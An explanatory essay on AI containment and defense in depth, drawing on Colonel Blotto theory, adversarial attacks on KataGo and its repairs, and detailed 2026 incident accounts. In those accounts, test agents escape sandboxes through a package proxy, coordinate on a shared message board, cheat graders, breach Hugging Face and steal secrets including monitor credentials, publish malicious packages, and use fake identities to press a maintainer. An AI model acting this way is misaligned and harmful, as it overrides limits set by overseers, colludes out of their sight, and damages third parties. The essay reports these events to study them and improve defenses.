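Arbital's draft notes describe limiting the options of an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, so severely that it has no interesting strategies left. It would still have some physical effects, just as a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but nobody expects an AI to be able to control anything that way. This is an extreme version of removing options and, like milder versions, it makes the AI less useful.

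### Capable tools on both sides

Defenders can also use AI to search for the paths they missed. If their tools find and close three quarters of the unlisted paths before the attacker searches, the attacker's chance of finding one in the earlier example falls from 20% to 5%, and the overall risk falls from about 21% to 6%. Whether defenders can do this depends partly on what kind of technology AI is.

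Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the view of AI as a separate species, a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. They think utopian and dystopian forecasts share this view. They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat AI. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor.

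On this view, a contest over a computer system is still between groups of people, and both can adopt the new tools. A group benefits from a more capable model only once it can use it. In his slides based on the paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods from the products built on them, their early use, and the longer period in which people and organizations adapt. He stresses the gap between models and products.

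That gap could slow attackers too, but a small criminal group may adapt faster than the organizations it attacks because it doesn't need a purchasing department's approval or assurance that the hospital's old software will keep working. Slow adoption therefore favors defenders only if attackers are at least as slow.

A critical reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason, which is that AI isn't normal and defenders therefore must not slow their own work on it while adversaries speed up. For computer security, the dispute matters most if AI systems become far more capable than the people using them. Access to the same tools as attackers helps defenders only while they can control those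 tools and understand the findings well enough to act on them.

### When more fronts help the weaker side

Differences in force are easier to analyze than differences in imagination. In the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two commanders each divide a fixed force among several fronts without seeing the other's plan. Whoever sends the larger force to a front wins it, and each commander tries to win as many fronts as possible. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) surveys what theorists have since proved about the game.

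If the strong side has at least n times the weak side's force and there are n fronts, it can match the weak side's whole force on every front and win them all. Once there are enough fronts, the weak side's average share is

weak side's force ÷ (2 × strong side's force)

This formula doesn't include the number of fronts. Adding fronts helps the weaker side only up to a certain number, which is higher when the sides are more unequal.

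| Weak side's force, compared with the strong side's | Strong side wins everything with up to | Weak side's share stops rising at | Weak side's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 fronts | 4 fronts | 25% |
| One fifth | 5 fronts | 10 fronts | 10% |
| One twentieth | 20 fronts | 40 fronts | 2.5% |

The weak side does best by leaving most fronts empty and varying unpredictably which ones it contests. If it has a fifth of the strong side's force, it leaves any given front empty 80% of the time. Where it does fight, it sends about as much as the strong side does and wins half the time, so it wins 10% of all fronts. The strong side has to put something on every front because it doesn't know which ones the weak side will contest.

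People seem to discover these plans for themselves. *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009) found that players in laboratory games behaved as the theory predicts. Those with fewer resources left some randomly chosen fronts empty, while those with more resources covered every front with varying amounts.

Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, let the players add fronts before fighting. The weak side adds fronts if the gap in resources exceeds a threshold, and the strong side never does. New fronts spread the strong side's force more thinly, so there are more fronts where the weak side happens to send more. A weak side that already has enough fronts, as in the third column of the table, would gain no further share by adding more.

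Other features of the game can also help the weak side. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) finds that when forces come in whole units, the weak side benefits if it has an even number of units and the strong side can't divide its own evenly among the fronts. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) studies a weaker player who knows what each front is worth against a stronger one who knows only how likely each possible value is. Knowing the values always raised the payoff the weaker player could guarantee, but how much depended on the player's strength and the details of the game. Either side in computer security could have this advantage, since a defender may know which machines matter and an intruder may have studied them longer.

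The benefit of extra fronts also depends on the rule that the larger force always wins. In a version that Kovenock and Roberson credit to Friedman, each side's chance of winning a front is its share of the force there. If the fronts are equally valuable, a side with a fifth of its opponent's force then wins a sixth of them on average. Adding more fronts doesn't raise that share, because a small force already has some chance everywhere.

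A strong side can answer the spread of fronts by investing in something that works on all of them. Kovenock and Roberson call this an infrastructure investment and give a high-tech command center as an example. They solve a game in which both sides pay for the force they use, but only one can buy a fixed amount of force for every front at a single price. That side's average profit is

fronts × force added to each front − price

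Suppose each front is worth 10, ordinary force costs 1 per unit, and one side can pay 12 to get three units on every front. That side's profit is 18 with ten fronts and 48 with 20, while the other side averages zero in both cases. Without the investment, both sides would average zero. The inner door behind the gates has the same advantage, because its cost need not rise with the number of routes through it. A login check for every service or an automatic update for every computer can give a defender this advantage, although a flaw in it would affect everything it protects.

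In Blotto, each side's payoff depends on the share of fronts it wins. An attacker with a fifth of the defender's force wins only ten fronts out of 100 on average, but it may need only one. When losing a single front is fatal to the defender, as in the game that Clark and Konrad studied, more fronts can keep helping the attacker after its share has stopped rising. Both commanders in Blotto also know every front from the start, so we can't use the game to test the claim that a smarter opponent will find a new one.

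### Weak players who beat superhuman Go programs

That claim can be tested in Go, which has fixed rules. A player can only place a stone or pass, but there are about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to search. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers looked for ways to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponents could look up the copy's response to any position but couldn't see its weights. The first opponent learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It lost all 1,000 games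 against a version with a simple rule added about when KataGo could pass.

The researchers then trained a new opponent against the repaired program. It learned to exploit a more serious flaw, luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The table gives its results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| Positions KataGo examined before each move | Games the opponent won |
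|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already superhuman at the first of these settings, and the last takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Searching further ahead helped, but not enough. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

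The winning opponent was a poor Go player that lost even to amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the opponent's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

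KataGo lost even though good replies were available under the rules and an ordinary player could find them. Many enthusiasts and professionals had worked with the program since 2019, but public use had not revealed the flaw. These results fit Yudkowsky's remark that a less capable agent can surprise a more capable one by searching somewhere else. They also show that "capability" covers more than one skill, since the opponent was bad at Go in general but very good at one thing that KataGo handled badly.

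### Repairs against opponents that adapt

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The old opponent did progressively worse, eventually winning none of 50 games against a later version. After further training, the opponent won 47% of games against that same version, still by capturing rings, when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

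Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly and trained new opponents against each. The first defense was the training on ring positions that KataGo's developers had done themselves. For the second, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an opponent looked for a way to win and KataGo then learned to stop it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

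| Defense | New opponent's method | Positions the defended program examined per move | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Unneeded gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last opponent | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, fresh opponent | Ring | 512 | 81% |
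| Nine rounds, fresh opponent | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different kind of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defenses withstood every new opponent, but they made attacks harder. The new opponent that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move almost always lost at 4,096. Still, reaching that 81% took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program.

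Nearly all the reliable new methods were variations on capturing a ring of stones. People hardly notice the differences between them and can easily teach a novice to defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the research, KataGo's developer said that two of the newer attacks were still ring attacks and suspected that the choice of variant had little significance.

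The third defense failed even though its network had a different design and had never trained on KataGo's games. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect the cause is self-play, which trained both programs. A program that practices only against copies of itself rarely meets an opponent that can exploit a mistake they all make. Changing the design did not remove the shared weakness, just as writing programs separately did not in Knight and Leveson's experiment. An amateur's judgment of ring positions might have added more protection than a second superhuman program.

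*ResTNet* (2024) reports better results from a network that mixes the old and new designs. It significantly reduced the average success rate of an existing ring-capturing program, which had been about 70%. But an existing attacker is easier to stop than a new one. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took much less computing power than finding it, with the searches using 18 times as much as the repairs over nine rounds. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, which would be the later, defensive stage that Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted. They also mention defenses that learn while the attacker is still practicing.

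How much of this applies to computer security depends on whether the attacker can practice. The Go researchers had a copy of their target that never changed, never raised an alarm and played as many games as they wanted. An attacker who can download a program or an AI model is in much the same position, unlike an intruder on a monitored network. The weak player also won only with the help of skilled researchers and a great deal of computing power. Training the first ring-capturing opponent took about 14% of KataGo's own training effort. Finally, a company can put other barriers behind the one that fails, while a Go program must face its opponent alone.

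Defenders came out ahead in one test with AI on both sides, but again only against fixed attacks. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), AI models wrote programs to extract a password from a guarded chatbot, and then wrote defenses that still had to let the chatbot answer harmless questions. Within ten rounds of writing defenses, none of the attacking programs in the test could get the password. Those programs came from the earlier stage and didn't adapt to the new defenses. The researchers suggest that the models were good at writing code and could patch a known loophole more easily than they could discover a new one. When attackers do adapt, limits built into an AI agent's design hold up better than detectors that look for malicious text, according to *AutoDojo* (2026).

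## How AI agents got past layered barriers in 2026

In the Go experiments, a weak player could practice indefinitely against a program that never raised an alarm. A company that tests AI agents for hacking skill can give them similar freedom by accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment that should have had no internet access and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

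That August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, with dates for the failures and the alarms. The company was describing its own mistakes, but it asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings.

### The isolation OpenAI intended

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in a program. OpenAI ran each attempt in its own sandbox and controlled the sandbox's network connections separately. When the agents needed software packages, they could get them through JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory downloaded packages from outside, so the agents didn't have to contact public sites themselves. OpenAI also intended agents on different tasks to work alone.

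An agent seemed to face two barriers, the sandbox and the network controls. On July 9, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox. It tried to reach the internet directly, but the network controls stopped it. It then reached the internet through the package service, which had its own connection that the network controls did not block.

In *OpenFace*, Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris says that a single vulnerable package proxy stood between the model and the internet. The dates support her description. Agents reached the internet through the proxy on July 8, a day before the first takeover of a virtual machine in OpenAI's account, so the sandbox apparently added no protection on that path.

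### Five signals

Agents had been misusing the package service for weeks. On May 12, an agent on a training task left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26, agents were also reaching the internet through it. OpenAI then received five signals that something was wrong.

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
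|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| July 5 | An alert followed an outage of the package service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on July 7 |
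| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity around the package service | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day |

The agents breached Hugging Face on July 11. The first signal came about six weeks earlier, the second about two weeks earlier and the third about six days earlier, so a firm response to any of them might have prevented the break-in. On June 27, responders had recognized that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. CISA's red team had exposed the same failure to respond firmly at one organization.

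One misunderstanding weakened the responses to all three early warnings, so they gave less protection than three independent responses would have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not yet understand what the messages and the internet access meant for containment. If three independent responses each had a 50% chance of ending the tests for good, the chance that none of them would do so would be only one in eight.

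In early July, OpenAI repaired the service by removing a login that many agents had shared, blocking the flawed parts and restricting the requests that agents could make. Three attempts to get out on July 6 failed. About 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again by exploiting a different flaw in the service that nobody had known about.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) calls the rebuild a band-aid and criticizes OpenAI for leaving a publicly known flaw in the Linux software underneath the service. On July 19, agents used a known Linux flaw to take over one of OpenAI's machines. An earlier fix would have protected that machine, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which took a different path.

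The last alarm came at 12:03 on July 19, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. A longer delay could have put that tool at risk.

### One service, several barriers

The package service delivered software, as OpenAI intended. It was also the network boundary for agents without internet access, and it gave supposedly separate agents a place to leave messages. The service was a common cause of failure for both barriers, because flaws in it weakened the network boundary and write access to it ended the separation between agents.

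Losing the separation mattered because agents could combine what they found. Suppose 100 agents work alone, and each needs two discoveries to get out. If an agent has a 1% chance of making each discovery, the chance that any one agent makes both is about 1%. If the agents share what they find, one can make the first discovery and another the second. The chance that the group has both is then

(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)² ≈ 40%

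With three discoveries, the chance is about 0.01% for agents working alone and 25% for agents that share. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a message board can do as much damage as a hole in the sandbox. Once the group has a way out, every agent that reads the board can use it.

Closing one path may not be enough if the attacker has learned to look for similar ones. Rebuilding the service erased the messages, but the models kept what they had learned. The agents that created a new board on July 8 ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the internet access existed. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data between agents, had risen sharply as training went on.

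Incomplete cleanup also helped agents get past barriers, as RAND had warned it could. On July 19, agents running a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access.

The test gave agents a reason to look for a way out. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Agents that could use more computing effort on a task were also more likely to join the discussion. Most already had the correct answers by cheating but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them. OpenAI therefore concluded that their extra work had not improved their scores.

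One agent recognized that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorized and paused, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead. Others declined to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. A model's restraint is a kind of barrier, but on a shared message board it was exposed to pressure from agents that had already abandoned theirs. One agent's refusal also had little effect when others could continue from the same messages.

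### Inside Hugging Face

The agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. They used login details left exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker process to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

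Some barriers held and limited the damage in particular places, though agents kept finding other paths elsewhere. Hugging Face's permissions blocked one agent from reading more of a cluster's secrets, and an agent's proposed change to private source code never reached the company's production systems. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing service, but Modal confirmed that the isolation around that customer had held.

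Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of a panel that the security-training organization held in late July, says the agents took tens of thousands of actions over one weekend before Hugging Face's staff contained them. This supports the intruder's dilemma, although the agents had already taken data. OpenAI's latest warning, an alert on July 19, came more than 11 days after the agents had regained internet access.

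The panel also warned that not every AI intruder will be so easy to notice. Nobody had told these agents to be stealthy, and they often repeated the same actions. Rob T. Lee of SANS recommended rehearsing for a model that an attacker has told to stay quiet. Decoys may help there because they react to what an intruder does, whereas tools that look for known attack patterns go out of date.

Hugging Face's responders tried to use commercial AI models to analyze evidence of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and reconstructed events in about a day, work that would once have taken three or four days. Moussouris therefore opposes tightening the safeguards on public models in response to the incident.

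### Safeguards that were off

OpenAI ran the tests without many of the protections in its public products. It wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, and filters that block hacking would have hidden them. The models also lacked the instructions to stay within bounds that public models receive, and nobody had set up monitoring of their written reasoning.

Afterward, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell, in some cases by 100-fold or more, when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

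A 100-fold reduction is large, but it may not be enough for many agents that can tell each other how to escape. If 300 of 1,000 runs would have attacked the infrastructure, about three would after the reduction. The chance that at least one run attacks is still about 95%, and its messages could help the others. The result also covers only what models try to do, not how well the sandbox would withstand the remaining attempts.

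OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It improved that monitoring after the incident using what it had learned about these agents, so the monitoring may give less warning of a different kind of attack. The run also continued after an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, so the rules for responding to alerts may matter more than the extra warning. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

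### Tests that were open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spanning six runs, in which a model got into a real organization's systems. The models were working in an environment built by the company Irregular. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

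That misunderstanding defeated two barriers, which is why telling an agent it has no internet access is useful only if it's true. It left the network open, and it made the models less cautious because they mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs. Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected it was on the internet but then convinced itself otherwise. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry's automatic checks removed it. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic considers this encouraging but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

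Anthropic later expanded its search to 481 million records, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. By then it knew of a fourth incident. The scan found all four again, each in a test built by the same partner, and no others as serious.

Google and Meta had similar problems. In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The barriers were weak. According to The National's *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test* (2026), the model used public information and guessed login details. It stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. Meta blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's tests for letting one of its models online, where it exploited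 a flaw in an outside service (ABC News, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). ComplexDiscovery identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and notes that Meta had not yet released a full report.

Irregular confirmed that the same problems caused these cases and says it has since fixed them. Three competing developers had therefore relied on the same contractor to isolate their models, so a fault in its setup affected all of them. Hiring an outside tester can give a developer a separate assessment of its model without adding an independent barrier around it.

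### Internet access by design

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking task by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

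Those rates are far higher than Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, but they measure something different. Anthropic searched a large collection of tests for runs in which a model reached the internet and broke into real systems. AISI's rates come from a single hard task, with the connection open, and include actions that failed. Mistakes in some of AISI's instructions also led agents to think they couldn't finish without going beyond the task's limits, although agents did so in some runs with correct instructions.

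The sandbox held. No agent tried to break out of it, and none needed to, because AISI had already given them a path to the outside. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

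Separate agents cooperated in this test as well. One left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed those instructions. A sandbox can't keep agents apart if all of them can write to the same website.

AISI's response was much faster than OpenAI's. On July 28, its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and the team declared an incident and stopped all the runs within an hour. But the agents' unauthorized activity had begun up to three days earlier, on July 25. AISI is now adding monitoring of tests as they run, and its staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

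| Tester | How agents reached the internet | What stopped or limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in a package service | Hugging Face's staff, and later OpenAI's |
| Anthropic | A connection left open by mistake | One model's own decision to stop, and a registry's automatic checks |
| Google | A connection left open by mistake | The model's own decision to stop |
| Meta | A connection left open by mistake | Not disclosed |
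| AISI | Deliberate access | AISI's alarm, and a maintainer's refusal |

Only OpenAI's agents had to defeat technical controls to get online, so the table supports the claim that testers misjudged which paths were open more strongly than the claim that agents can get through any set of barriers. The table may also be incomplete, since outside investigators were still finding traces of agents on public websites in late September, according to Green.

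### Whether a sandbox is enough

The incidents revived the argument over attack surface. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) wrote that using an ordinary virtual machine to hold a capable agent "won't work." He was introducing a test by another writer, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from such machines often enough to convince that writer that they can't hold a capable agent. The writer blamed "too much attack surface" and noted that even a harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more to exploit.

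According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the agent also attacked Firecracker, virtual machine software designed to have as few features as possible. The agent froze the computer but didn't escape, though the passage adds that it might have with more time. One test can't establish how much safer Firecracker is, but the result gives some support to the case for removing options, because the agent had the same abilities in both tests and did worse against the smaller attack surface.

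By contrast, OpenAI concluded from its own incident that every security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks. It now puts high-risk code in virtual machines and restricts their network access at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. It is also adding decoys and continually using its own models to attack its defenses.

At Hugging Face, agents got past one barrier after another over many hours and kept what they had gained. OpenAI therefore overstates the protection that several independent controls provide when it argues that agents must defeat all of them simultaneously. Attackers have to do that only if defenders repair each control, or shut the attackers out, before the next one falls. This is Lohn's delay strategy, and it depends on speed. Agents took up to 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, so a response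 within an hour of a good alarm could have stopped them partway.

After July 20, OpenAI also removed the package service from the research environment instead of looking for its next flaw. It then limited outside connections to a short list of approved destinations. The two readings of the incident therefore conflict less in practice than in principle. Having too many features gave the agents a way out, which they could keep using because there were too few independent barriers.

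The SANS panel leaned toward defense in depth. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack saw no new attack methods in the incident, even though the agents found new flaws, and he judged the agents well below the best human attackers. Mogull, who wrote *Core Collapse*, thought only the swarm of cooperating agents was new. The panel thought defense in depth still works but now has to hold everywhere at once, which is close to the defender's dilemma. Ciaran Martin of SANS called the incident a failure of testing and containment, which engineers can fix. The panel met before OpenAI published its technical report, so its members didn't have the full history of missed signals.

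Green assesses other people's arguments about whether sandboxing can contain such agents. Much of his evidence concerns failures around the sandbox, such as the ignored warning in May and the known flaw that OpenAI left open. These failures don't establish how well a carefully run sandbox would work, but they do show that a real one depends on people acting on warnings and fixing known flaws.

The hardening did not stop agents from getting out. Green reports that an agent contacted a remote chatbot through the network service that looks up internet addresses, which, like the package service, is software that supports ordinary work. This time OpenAI noticed, and in September, about a month after publishing its plans, it paused further training of its latest internal model in response.
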